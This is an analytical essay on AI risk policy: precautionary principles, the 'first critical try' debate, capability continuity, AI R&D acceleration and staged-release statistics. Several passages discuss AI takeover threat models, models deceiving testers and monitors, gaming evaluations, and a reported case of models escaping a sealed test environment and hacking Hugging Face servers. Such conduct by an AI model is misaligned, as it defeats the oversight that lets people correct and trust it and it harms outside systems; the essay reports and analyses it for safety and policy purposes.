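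If a model helps someone attack with a pathogen, the first successful attack might kill thousands of people, nobody can recall a contagious disease, and the attacker has good reason to disguise the requests as ordinary research. Developers therefore can't rely on releasing the model, watching for misuse and fixing problems as they appear. Many attempts would sicken few people or none, though, and it is unclear how to treat them under DeepMind's definition, which covers incidents that have caused severe harm. SB 53 is clearer because it defines catastrophic risk, and a failed attack in which a model gave expert-level help would be strong evidence of that risk even with no casualties.

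One of OpenAI's risk tiers begins when a model can meaningfully help someone with basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat. Precaution is practical here because testers can measure that ability before anyone uses it to do harm.

Shah and colleagues describe an AI agent that runs a power grid, doesn't know that a transmission line needs maintenance, and overloads it. Engineers can learn from a local power cut of that kind. A hacker who uses AI against the grid may cause the same power cut, but can choose the worst moment, strike many places at once and conceal the preparation. A long national blackout could kill far more than 50 people and might also meet DeepMind's standard.

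SB 53 might not cover a cyberattack by a hacker who closely supervises the model, unless the model evades its developer's control. The law's cyberattack provision applies only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight, and its provision about helping people is limited to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI's framework is broader because it covers the risk of enabling large cyberattacks by anyone, including attacks on critical systems.

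**A slow loss of human influence.** Wentworth quotes a scenario by Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, in which AI systems become very good at improving whatever people can measure. Eventually, companies increase their profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators, and police forces reduce complaints by suppressing them. People correct the measures until the corrections become too complicated to manage. Their control over society weakens, and most people may never agree that something has gone wrong.

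This might be the worst of the five cases, and the definitions handle it least well because all three refer to an incident and this case has none. Shah and colleagues classify harms for which no single person or system is at fault as "structural risks" and leave them out of their paper, saying they often need new norms or institutions. OpenAI lists harmful manipulation, including election interference, but says that monitoring after release may deal with it better than testing beforehand. Monitoring could catch particular campaigns, but it is much less likely to catch a gradual change in who makes society's decisions, especially if it relies on the measures that have stopped working.

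### Ruling out a disaster by calculation

When a harm is too severe to let happen, people need some way other than observation to find out whether it will. DeepMind's example is the fear that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Edward Teller raised it at a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, as Wiescher and Langanke (2024) recount in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*. A fission bomb produces temperatures at which light nuclei can fuse and release more energy. If nitrogen in the air or hydrogen in the oceans sustained that reaction, one bomb could burn the planet. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* describes how Robert Oppenheimer took the problem to Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the Manhattan Project.

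A staged release could not have safely tested whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, because the first explosion to do so would have caused the whole disaster. The physicists instead calculated how fast the air would gain energy from fusing nuclei and how fast it would lose energy as radiation. The reaction can spread only if the air gains energy faster than it loses it.

They had done the decisive calculations before the first bomb test in July 1945, and three of them wrote up the results in a 1946 report. Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* quotes their conclusion that energy losses always exceed gains, even with "rather extravagant assumptions" about how readily nitrogen reacts. They found it disquieting that the ratio of losses to gains fell as the temperature rose, to a minimum of about 1.6. But Discover's *The Fear of Setting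 the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the same report as saying that reaching such temperatures would have taken far larger bombs than anyone was then planning. Even with such bombs, electrons would have passed energy to light fast enough to make a chain reaction in air impossible.

This worked because the physicists had a single, well-specified disaster to rule out and a theory that described it. In an essay from the time of the US Navy's first postwar bomb tests, later put online by the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Bethe (2020) said the calculation needed only existing nuclear theory and no assumptions beyond "well explored phenomena". When the physicists were unsure of a quantity, they could choose a pessimistic value and check whether the conclusion still held. The theory rested on years of laboratory experiments, so they had still learned by trial and error, but in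 experiments that couldn't cause the disaster.

Expert calculation can still go wrong. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, describes Castle Bravo, an American thermonuclear test in 1954. Its designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15, and the fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation. The designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. A safety margin on the reactions physicists include doesn't protect against one they leave out. The argument about the atmosphere was more robust, because it compared total gains with total losses and allowed generously for the gains.

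Nobody has a theory of AI models that would support a similar calculation. Developers can't yet write down the conditions under which a model would turn against them, then use pessimistic numbers to show that it won't. They have to rely on experiments with systems too weak to cause the disaster, and researchers disagree about how much they can learn from these experiments.

### The first critical try

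In *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022) argues that people have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time they run an AI system that could kill everyone if it had the wrong goals. He did not consider the problem impossible for human science, given a hundred years and "unlimited retries", but he worries that a failed attempt would leave nobody to try again.

In his 2026 essay he compares the problem to the Mars Observer, a NASA probe that cost $813 million. NASA knew the relevant physics, had flown earlier probes and could test equipment on the ground. But after an eleven-month flight, it lost contact with the probe three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely explanation is that propellant vapours had leaked past a valve, built up in the fuel lines and exploded when the engine restarted. No ground test had reproduced eleven months of slow leakage in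 zero gravity.

He thinks the gap between test and reality is worse for AI, because the system may recognize the difference. A weak system that reasons correctly will conclude that it couldn't win a conflict with humanity, so its good behaviour is weak evidence of what it would do if it could win. Similarly, you can't learn whether to trust someone with a billion dollars by lending them ten.

In *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, Joe Carlsmith (2024) asks what would have to be true for there to be a first critical try. He ties the idea to a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning roughly that AI systems could kill or disempower all humans if they tried, and distinguishes four forms of this advantage.

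| Form of advantage | What would be enough to disempower humanity | Carlsmith on avoiding it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent tries to take over | Possible, and worth working towards |
| Coordination | Several agents agree to try and can work together | Harder, since people may need some AI agents to restrain others |
| Short-term correlation | Many agents seek power at about the same time, without a plan | Harder still, since blocking communication isn't enough |
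| Long-term correlation | Many agents seek power over a longer period, without a plan | Easier than the short-term form, since people have time to correct each case |

Carlsmith also points out that having only one try is not alarming in itself. Anyone who drinks from a bottle of water is making a critical try at not being poisoned, but poison is very unlikely. People also sometimes succeed at difficult things the first time, as they did with the moon landing, by practising in less dangerous settings that are similar enough to the real one. And people can learn from AI failures that don't kill everyone, for example by catching a system trying to take over. The important question is then how similar weak systems are to strong ones in the relevant ways, and Carlsmith doesn't try to settle it.

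Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, accepts that there will be a critical try but says people can learn a lot before it. He also doubts that developers must make one enormous leap from weak systems to strong ones, because they can keep training and checking as capability gradually rises. In a similar spirit, Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes making it a top priority to build and test safeguards that catch a misaligned model and let developers correct it.

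However, Christiano expects companies to be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so reality won't "force us" to solve it in time. This concession counts heavily against relying on observe and mitigate. Google fixed its pizza advice because everyone could see it was absurd, but customers won't complain about a model that does excellent work and would betray them only if it could succeed.

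Yudkowsky replies that he never denied that people can learn from weaker systems, and that the issue is whether they can learn enough. A commenter on his 2026 essay observed that the disagreement is then about how much of what people learn carries over, and that the essay offers no way to measure this. That seems right. The space probes show that even good engineers with excellent theory can fail. That is a reason for humility, but it doesn't establish how often lessons from one AI model hold for the next.

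In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, Max Harms (2025) imagines a very careful team that starts with a roughly human-level AI, trained to accept correction and mostly under control. The team inspects the system's internal workings, sets traps for it, and tries to improve it step by step. He guesses there is a 25 percent chance that a sudden jump in capability would ruin the project, a 50 percent chance that deception would, and a 70 percent chance that confusion about the goal would. If these risks are independent, the chance of success is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11 percent. He calls the plan reckless, but he doesn't think anyone can know in advance that it would fail.

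Wentworth answered that the team would be fooling itself about its evidence. Developers can reward a system for output that looks as if it has searched its own mind for hostile plans, but they can't reward the search directly, and faking one may be easier. Harms compares this to teaching algebra, where passing each harder test is some evidence that a student understands, even if no test is conclusive. The comparison is good for skills but weaker for motives, because a student can't pass a hard algebra test just by wanting to look competent, whereas a capable system could pass a test of loyalty by wanting to look loyal. Practice on weaker systems should therefore teach developers most about flaws that the systems can't or have no reason to hide, and least about what a system would do once it could get away with disloyalty.

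## Precaution before the evidence is in

People still disagree about how much anyone can learn before a first critical try, and developers have to choose safeguards before this is settled. Environmental lawyers have faced a similar problem for decades with chemicals, fisheries and the climate. Their answer is the precautionary principle, a name for several rules with very different requirements.

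The mildest precautionary rule comes from the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, where governments agreed that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. It doesn't oblige anyone to act, and it doesn't specify how much evidence is enough.

In the 1998 Wingspread Statement, a group of scientists, lawyers and activists went much further and argued that whoever promotes an activity should carry the burden of proof. Drug regulation works roughly this way, since a company can't sell a new drug until it has shown a regulator that the drug is safe and effective. For AI, how strict such a rule is would depend almost entirely on what counts as proof, because nobody can show that a general-purpose model is harmless in every possible use.

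Another rule, which decision theorists call maximin, is meant for catastrophes whose probability is unknown. People following it choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Applied without limits, maximin would keep people at home all day to avoid traffic accidents. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended it only under conditions he took from John Rawls: there are no reliable probabilities, people care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options risk something unacceptable. Gardiner added that the feared outcomes must be realistic.

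### Sunstein's objection

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein criticized the strong form of the precautionary principle, which demands precaution against any activity that might do serious harm. He does not object to the Rio rule. He argued that the strong form forbids every option, including doing nothing. A regulator who delays a drug for more tests protects some patients from its side effects but leaves others to die of the disease. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. Sunstein thought the strong form seems to provide guidance only because people notice some risks, especially vivid ones, and overlook others.

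This objection works well against a rule that treats every conceivable harm alike. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), Daniel Steel repaired the rule by requiring consistency, so that people may use it to justify a precaution only if it would not also rule out that precaution. Delaying a chatbot for six months would pass this test if the delay was meant to prevent a pandemic and the harm it caused was some lost office work, but delaying a model that hospitals needed might not.

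Sunstein's replacement is narrower. Where the worst case is catastrophic and nobody can assign it a probability, he would have regulators try to eliminate it, provided they also consider the precaution's costs and any new dangers it creates. If they can estimate the probability even roughly, they can often decide by simple multiplication. Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million and halves the chance of a harm worth $1 trillion. It is worth buying if that chance is above 0.01 percent, so regulators who disagree about whether the chance is 0.1 percent or 5 percent should still agree to buy it.

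Even the narrow principle needs a way to decide which catastrophes to take seriously. Anyone can imagine a catastrophe, and imagined catastrophes can call for opposite precautions. Someone might want to slow AI development for fear that AI will cause a pandemic, or speed it up for fear of a natural pandemic that only AI could stop.

### The evidence dilemma

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that governments initiated at their 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks comes slowly and is hard to assess. Acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report does not recommend a particular policy.

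Shah and colleagues took the term from the report's first edition and applied it to a developer's research. They concede that safeguards based on limited evidence are more likely to be counterproductive, and that researchers may spend time on measures that prove infeasible or unnecessary. But a research team that guesses wrong loses time and money, while a bad law can stay in force for decades, so research and legislation should not require the same evidence.

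Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The companies did not wait for an attack or for a clear demonstration that the models could help with one.

Delaying a decision also doesn't always produce better evidence, and the evidence can get worse. The same report finds that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models more often recognize that they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests.

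### Acting now or deferring

Shah and colleagues propose a middle course between acting on every fear and waiting for proof. Developers should work on safeguards now if they can already foresee how a dangerous capability would arise, but if the danger needs capabilities that aren't yet on the horizon, they should wait until they know more. Safeguards are easier to design once people know how a capability works, and some fears will turn out to be unfounded. For instance, OpenAI's early cap on the length of GPT-3's output guarded against a form of propaganda that mattered less than the company had expected.

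In April 2025 they sorted a number of dangers this way.

| Danger | Decision | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals use a model for cyberattacks | Act | A model had already found a flaw in real software |
| A model sabotages the AI research it is doing | Act | It can do the kind of research people do, which tests can measure |
| A model uses concepts that people can't easily follow | Act | Overseers with AI help can probably manage a moderately stronger system |
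| A model's goals drift while it reasons | Defer | Reasoning during use seemed far too weak for this |
| A model edits its own weights | Defer | They did not expect it in the foreseeable future |
| Superintelligence brings new dangers | Defer | Nobody knows what capabilities it would have |

This sorting gives priority to catastrophes with a foreseeable route, which answers the question that Sunstein's narrow principle leaves open. It also resembles Gardiner's condition that the outcomes be realistic. But a danger without a foreseeable route may still be real, so deferring is safe only if somebody will notice in time when a route appears.

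The table's entry on drifting goals leaves much to judgement. Shah and colleagues say developers should keep watching how well models learn new skills while in use, and mention ARC-AGI as a benchmark for this, but they don't name a score at which they would stop deferring. A developer who wanted to keep deferring could probably always find a reason, so it would be better to write down beforehand what result would reopen the question.

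### What deferring assumes about progress

Deferring depends on an assumption that Shah and colleagues call approximate continuity, which is that general capabilities rise fairly smoothly as developers add computation, data and research effort. If that is true, a developer can extrapolate a little from today's models and prepare for what the next few increases in scale might bring. If a model could go from useless at planning a cyberattack to excellent at it in one step, a deferred danger could become real before anyone had begun to address it.

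The argument doesn't require improvement to be perfectly smooth. A sudden improvement is tolerable if it is rare, affects only a narrow skill, and doesn't take the model straight from incapable to reliable. The reasoning is that severe harm usually requires a complex plan, and a plan fails if the model is unreliable at any important part of it.

There is decent evidence that AI capabilities improve continuously. Shah and colleagues cite a study in which researchers predicted scores on broad benchmarks from models trained with a tenth of the computation, and were wrong by at most 20 percentage points. Individual tasks are less predictable, but a leap from guessing to more than 90 percent correct is very rare. Shah and colleagues found only a few, including GPT-3's on a set of arithmetic word problems, and the two they describe came with roughly a tenfold or greater increase in training computation.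 An error of 20 points could still matter a great deal if the task is helping someone make a weapon.

Some apparent jumps in capability disappear when researchers change the measurement. A test that gives no credit for a nearly correct answer will show no progress for a long time and then a sudden gain, while a test that gives partial credit shows steady improvement. Shah and colleagues are wary of relying on this, because people often care about all-or-nothing results, such as whether a program works, and researchers may find the smoother measure only after the jump.

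A jump in capability can also happen after release. Somebody outside the company may make a model much more capable by finding a new way to prompt it or connect it to other software. Every user of the released model could then have abilities that nobody had tested for safety, which Shah and colleagues call potentially destabilizing. But they also value deployment because users collectively are likely to discover abilities that the developer missed. A release can therefore reveal a dangerous ability while giving it to people who shouldn't have it, which is a reason to widen access slowly.

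### Whether the lessons carry over

In its March 2025 post, OpenAI drew a stronger conclusion from continuity, that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety", because developers learn about the next system from each one. The post later adds an important caveat that insights from earlier models or different training methods are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. It also makes the precautionary point that the best time to act is before risks fully materialize.

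A safeguard can fail abruptly even when capabilities improve smoothly. Human feedback, for example, works as long as people can tell good output from bad. As models improve, raters may keep up for years and then lose that ability within one or two model generations. OpenAI made a similar point in 2023, when it wrote that its techniques relied on human supervision and would not scale to superintelligence.

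The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of extinction from superintelligent AI, published *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* in a series of essays that speak only for their individual authors. The essay criticizes OpenAI for leaving its 2023 warning out of the later post. OpenAI had cited its work on AI-written critiques, which help people notice flaws in a model's output, as an example of a method that scales. But that work dated from 2022, before the warning, so it can't have resolved the concern behind it.

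The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) expects "phase changes", points at which existing precautions stop working or no longer fit the threats. He thinks the worst of these will probably come as the stakes rise, because the abilities that let a model get past its safeguards also make it dangerous once it has done so. He also doubts that several layers of defence protect as well as they seem to, since a model that can deceive its testers can probably also deceive the monitors, and the layers may then all fail together. He grants that layers help more against misuse and ordinary malfunctions.

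He is persuasive about the danger, but he doesn't show when a phase change will come. His list of past discontinuities, which includes GPT-3 and GPT-4, consists partly of models that impressed people but that developers did not lose control of.

Whether a lesson carries over to later models probably depends on what it was about. OpenAI learned from GPT-3 that spammers would try to use its models. That lesson was about people, and spammers are still around. It is much riskier to carry over a lesson that was true only because the model was weak, such as the finding that it couldn't do serious damage even if it tried. Shah and colleagues accept this kind of argument for the models of early 2025 but warn that it "may stop applying soon".

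The MIRI essay also rejects the idea that people can learn about stronger systems only by building them. It cites the many large animals that died out around the time humans reached their region as evidence that a more intelligent species has a powerful advantage. This is a reasonable use of existing evidence, but the comparison is loose. People design, train and test AI systems, while the animals had no such control over humans. The extinctions are therefore some reason for concern, but they are very little help in estimating the odds of a similar outcome with AI.

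The essay essentially demands the Wingspread rule. If a company says it is building something far more intelligent than humanity that might kill everyone, the company has to show that it won't. Sunstein's objection is weaker here than usual because few of the harms from waiting are as bad as extinction. It still has some force, since a company that waits may be overtaken by a less careful one. Shah and colleagues likewise write that restraint by one developer may not accomplish much.

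### Predictable and still too fast

Continuous progress can still be fast. Shah and colleagues assume that progress is smooth relative to inputs such as computation and research effort, but explicitly make no assumption about progress over calendar time. The MIRI essay argues that OpenAI confused continuity with slowness. OpenAI's post calls progress continuous and manageable, but also predicts a world more different from today's than today's is from the 1500s. The essay reads this as centuries of change in a few years, which is slightly unfair, because OpenAI said only that the transformation would start within a few years. But the essay's main point, that a very rapid change isn't safe just because it is predictable, still holds.

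A simple growth model, which Shah and colleagues take from economics, shows how smooth progress can become extremely fast. Let A be the efficiency of AI software. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers c, so that research effort is c times A. Then

dA/dt = θc^λ A^γ, where γ = λ − β + 1

Here θ is a constant, λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If λ is larger than β, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before. If the difference is 0.5 and the first doubling takes 12 months, the next three take about 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months, and in theory infinitely many doublings occur before month 42. A plot of efficiency against research effort would show no jump. A safety team that always needed six months to respond would be too slow from the fourth doubling on.

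Nobody knows whether λ is larger than β. For computer chess, where the data are best, the estimated ratio of λ to β is 0.83, which would mean progress slows down. In several other fields the middle estimate is above 1, but the data are too limited to be sure. The model also leaves out experiments, which need computing time as well as ideas, so it probably makes growth look too easy. On the other hand, it holds the number of computers fixed, while companies keep buying more.

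The best evidence about a real company is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems. METR's staff spent 11 weeks studying internal data on released and unreleased models, computation and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI. They found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

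The public evidence for a doubling is somewhat shaky. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR found other evidence more informative, but Anthropic redacted most of it, saying it could help competitors. The redacted evidence may not settle the matter either, because METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

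In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, calculates what a doubling in the pace of progress would imply for software. Progress comes from more computation and better software, and METR was confident that faster growth in computation doesn't explain the acceleration, so software must account for all of it. If software supplied half of the earlier growth, it must now improve three times as fast. If it supplied two-thirds, it must improve two and a half times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty.

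Software research needs both labour and computation for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up, so a speed-up of two to three times requires four to nine times the labour. Ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra guesses that today's figure is about ten times. She notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, which is weak support for her guess. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticized the company's reliance on a staff survey, partly because people are bad at answering such questions.

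Even a speed-up well below twofold would hurt a strategy that relies on reacting. Suppose a government needs 18 months to get from noticing a problem to having a rule in force. If the pace of AI progress doubled, models would advance in that time as much as they used to in three years. Outsiders may also be late to notice the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump, at its Mythos model, and otherwise a steady pace. The sustained acceleration is visible only when the unreleased models are included.

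Shah and colleagues foresaw this problem and proposed using AI to speed up safety research too. They expected safety and capabilities research to gain at roughly similar rates, at least for a while, because both involve tasks such as running experiments and building datasets. That is plausible for those tasks, but METR's estimate is about well-defined tasks, and a lot of safety research consists of deciding what to measure or whether an argument is good. If AI remains much better at work that a computer can check, capabilities research will probably gain more, and the dangers on the deferred list will arrive before the research meant to deal with them.

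### The case for resilience

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect capabilities to improve quickly, but they doubt that society will change as fast. They think the pace of social change depends more on how fast people and organizations can adapt. For example, AI may find new drugs sooner, but clinical trials will still take years unless somebody reforms them. They criticize both the executives who expect superintelligence to remove such obstacles and the industry's opponents who see slowing AI down as the main way to stay safe.

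They prefer a broad portfolio of defences in which making models safe is only one part. They call societal resilience the most neglected part and want it to become central. This might mean patching software faster, keeping hospitals able to work without their computers, or detecting outbreaks earlier. The idea fits Wildavsky's view that resilience is better than prevention where prediction is poor.

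Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and faster patching helps against attackers whichever company's model they use. It also helps against human hackers, so the money isn't wasted if the fears about AI prove exaggerated. Few people would be worse off for it, which makes it one of the better answers to Sunstein. Shah and colleagues include a version of it in their own plan, in which AI systems help repair flaws in critical infrastructure before attackers can exploit them.

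But slow institutions protect people less well against attackers than against sudden economic change, because a criminal gang doesn't need the approval that a hospital needs before it adopts a new system. The argument also has limited force inside an AI company, where METR found no obvious bottleneck. Resilience has to exist before the harm occurs, so a government that builds it now is taking a precaution on incomplete evidence, as it would be if it restricted models, though building resilience is much less controversial. Some of the harms people fear most, such as a permanent loss of control over AI, would also destroy the ability to recover.

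Kapoor and colleagues take seriously the possibility that AI could automate AI research, and they have tested for it. In their first trials, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents had written. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. This is consistent with METR's results, which mostly cover tasks with checkable answers. But it makes Cotra's most dramatic scenario, in which simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, look less likely, unless progress on checkable tasks is enough to get there.

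### How much evidence policy should require

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in an earlier Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, that governments should make reducing uncertainty a policy goal in its own right. They warned that drastic measures against superintelligence could make things worse if AI turns out to be a more ordinary technology. Concentrating AI in a few companies, for instance, would be a serious harm to accept for protection against a danger that never came.

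Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warned of the opposite mistake in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They accepted that evidence is indispensable, but argued that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. They also argued that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries had used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. The MIRI essay also draws a comparison with tobacco, citing a 1954 industry advertisement that questioned the statistics on lung cancer. The comparison shows that companies can exploit uncertainty, but it can't show that AI is as dangerous as cigarettes, because researchers already had statistics on smokers who had died and nobody has similar data on AI takeovers.

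These writers disagree less than they seem to. Casper and his co-authors wanted the first regulations to help people identify and study risks, which would also reduce uncertainty. A duty to report incidents or admit outside evaluators is a fairly small burden and easy to repeal, so weak evidence should be enough to justify it. A ban on training stronger models needs much more evidence, because it gives up large benefits and may be hard to reverse.

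A high standard of evidence is also a problem when the company holds the evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's safety policy also has a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which applies if the company observes or expects a doubling of its pace. In the first week of November, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who quotes the filing, thought the company had already crossed it.

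Outsiders can't tell which of them is right while most of the evidence is secret. If legislators insist on strong public evidence, Anthropic's redactions help determine when they can act. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full METR report, which might let legislators weigh the evidence without giving it to Anthropic's competitors.

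## Releasing in stages

A developer that can't yet tell how dangerous a model is can release it in stages, deciding before each one whether to widen access. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 experts about this and 26 other ways to reduce the risks of large AI models. They describe a developer starting with few users and applications, then widening access as rigorous monitoring makes it more confident that the model is safe. If the developer plans to publish the weights, it runs the model as a hosted service first.

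Companies usually go through some of the following stages, in roughly this order.

| Stage | Who has the model | What the developer can find out | What it can still undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's own staff | How the model behaves on real work | It can switch the model off, but can't reverse what the model did to outside systems |
| Vetted partners | Organizations the developer has checked | How the model does in specialist work | It can cut off any partner, but partners keep what they learned |
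| Limited public access | Volunteers, a small share of users, or customers with a usage cap | What ordinary people ask for and how they react | It can withdraw the model while few people rely on it |
| General access | Anyone, or anyone who pays | Rare harms, determined misuse, slow changes in habits | It can return everyone to an earlier version, at some cost to people who rely on the new one |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the model | What people do once they can modify it | Almost nothing |

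Even the narrowest stage can harm outsiders. OpenAI's trial of a long-running model among its own staff stayed small enough to pause. But in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, one of them unreleased, had broken out of a sealed test environment and hacked into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face, according to eNCA's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026), an AFP report. A stage limits how many people use a model, which limits the harm only if it comes from how people use the model. A model that can act on the internet may do damage before it has any customers.

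The last step, releasing the weights, most reduces what a developer can undo. While the model is hosted, the developer can add a filter, block a user or replace the model for everyone at once. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can publish a better version, but nobody has to use it. The developer also loses control of the safeguards. Several experts surveyed by Uuk and colleagues thought people could get around "unlearning", which removes a dangerous ability from a model, especially if the model is open or they can train it further.

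Open weights also have safety benefits. Some of the same experts thought that outside researchers could find more with full access to a model than by sending requests to a hosted one. That is a good argument for giving the weights to selected researchers, but a weaker one for giving them to everybody, because the developer can't withdraw the model after a public release, as it could at any earlier stage.

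### What a stage is for

A developer may hold a model at one stage to learn about it, to keep a capability away from people who would misuse it, or to give defenders a head start. Companies often give all three reasons, but who should have access and how to decide when to start the next stage differ for each.

To learn from an early stage of release, a developer needs users who resemble the people who will get the model next. Google's trial of AI Overviews on a small share of live searches met this condition fairly well. The developer can end the stage when it has observed enough uses well enough to accept the risk of the next stage.

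To keep a capability from bad actors, a developer has to limit access to users it trusts, and it may never have a reason to end that stage. It will learn very little about misuse from these users. Twenty carefully chosen companies would probably use a model for a month without committing a crime with it, however useful the model would be to criminals. The developer can still learn what the model can do. If a partner uses it to find a serious flaw in a bank's software, a thief might be able to find the same flaw with it.

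Giving defenders a head start makes sense when the same ability helps both attack and defence. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* offers governments, healthcare providers, telecommunications services and other priority defenders early access to advanced models, so that they can build better defences before new threats arrive. The program's success depends on how many vulnerable systems they repair in time, and a month without attacks is little evidence of success if the flaws remain.

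Staged release suits software unusually well because a programmer can write one fix and send it to millions of machines. It helps less with biological weapons, because early warning may help a government stock medicines or detect outbreaks better, but it can't make a whole population immune in a few days.

### How rare harms pass through small stages

A small stage can look perfectly safe when the model isn't. Suppose a developer watches n uses of a model and sees no harm. If each use independently causes harm with probability p, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. Setting that chance at 5 percent gives

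(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If no events occur in n uses, the 95 percent upper bound on the event rate is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no events would be less than 5 percent. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

For a harm that occurs once in a million uses, the numbers are as follows.

| Uses | Chance that the harm appears at least once | Expected number of cases | Upper bound on the rate if no case appears |
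|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.001 | 1 in 333 |
| 100,000 | 10% | 0.1 | 1 in 33,000 |
| 1 million | 63% | 1 | 1 in 333,000 |
| 3 million | 95% | 3 | 1 in 1 million |
| 100 million | Practically 100% | 100 | 1 in 33 million |

A trial of 100,000 uses would most likely miss this harm, and a full release with 100 million uses would then cause it about 100 times. A popular product can reach that many uses very quickly.

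The same rule can help a developer choose the size of the next stage. After n uses with no cases, a stage of m uses could produce up to about 3m/n cases and still be consistent with that record. A stage ten times as large as the last could therefore produce up to about 30 cases, and one a thousand times as large up to about 3,000. These figures are pessimistic, and the real number may be zero. But if each case is a death, even the tenfold step is hard to justify on a clean record alone, whereas 3,000 silly answers about pizza might be tolerable.

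The rule assumes that the developer would notice every case. If the developer hears about only one case in ten, the bound rises to 30/n, and a trial of 100,000 uses can't rule out a rate of about one in 3,300. The rule also assumes that the uses are independent. A developer learns much less from 100,000 requests by a few customers doing the same job than from 100,000 by unrelated people with different purposes.

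It also treats harm as accidents that happen at a steady rate, which isn't how attackers behave. They may do nothing for months, and once one discovers how to misuse a model, that person can repeat the method and teach it to others.

### Counting deaths on the road

Driverless cars are a good test of this arithmetic because people already know how often human drivers kill someone. In 2016 two researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, worked out how far the cars would have to drive to prove themselves. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, took the American death rate for 2013, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles. They then calculated

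n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

Here C is the desired level of confidence, 95 percent, and R is the probability of driving one mile without a death. The formula gives 275 million miles, all driven without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

Kalra and Paddock presented this as a lower bound, since real cars will sometimes be in fatal crashes. To estimate its cars' death rate to within 20 percent, a developer would have to observe about 96 deaths. If the cars were as dangerous as human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars. They concluded that test-driving alone couldn't establish how safe the cars were before the public started using them. Injuries are far more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so a few million miles could be enough to learn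 something useful about the injury rate.

Google's test cars had driven themselves about 1.3 million miles by 2015, as Kalra and Paddock noted, and none of their crashes was fatal. Under the 3/n rule, that record could rule out only death rates above about 230 per 100 million miles, roughly 200 times the rate for human drivers.

Suppose a company's cars reach 270 million miles, just short of the lower bound. The company would have nearly proved them no deadlier than human drivers only if nobody had died in a crash involving one of them. Somebody has to count the deaths, because each one changes the result a good deal.

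| Deaths in 270 million miles | 95% upper bound on deaths per 100 million miles | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.11 | 275 million |
| 1 | 1.76 | 435 million |
| 2 | 2.33 | 578 million |
| 3 | 2.87 | 711 million |

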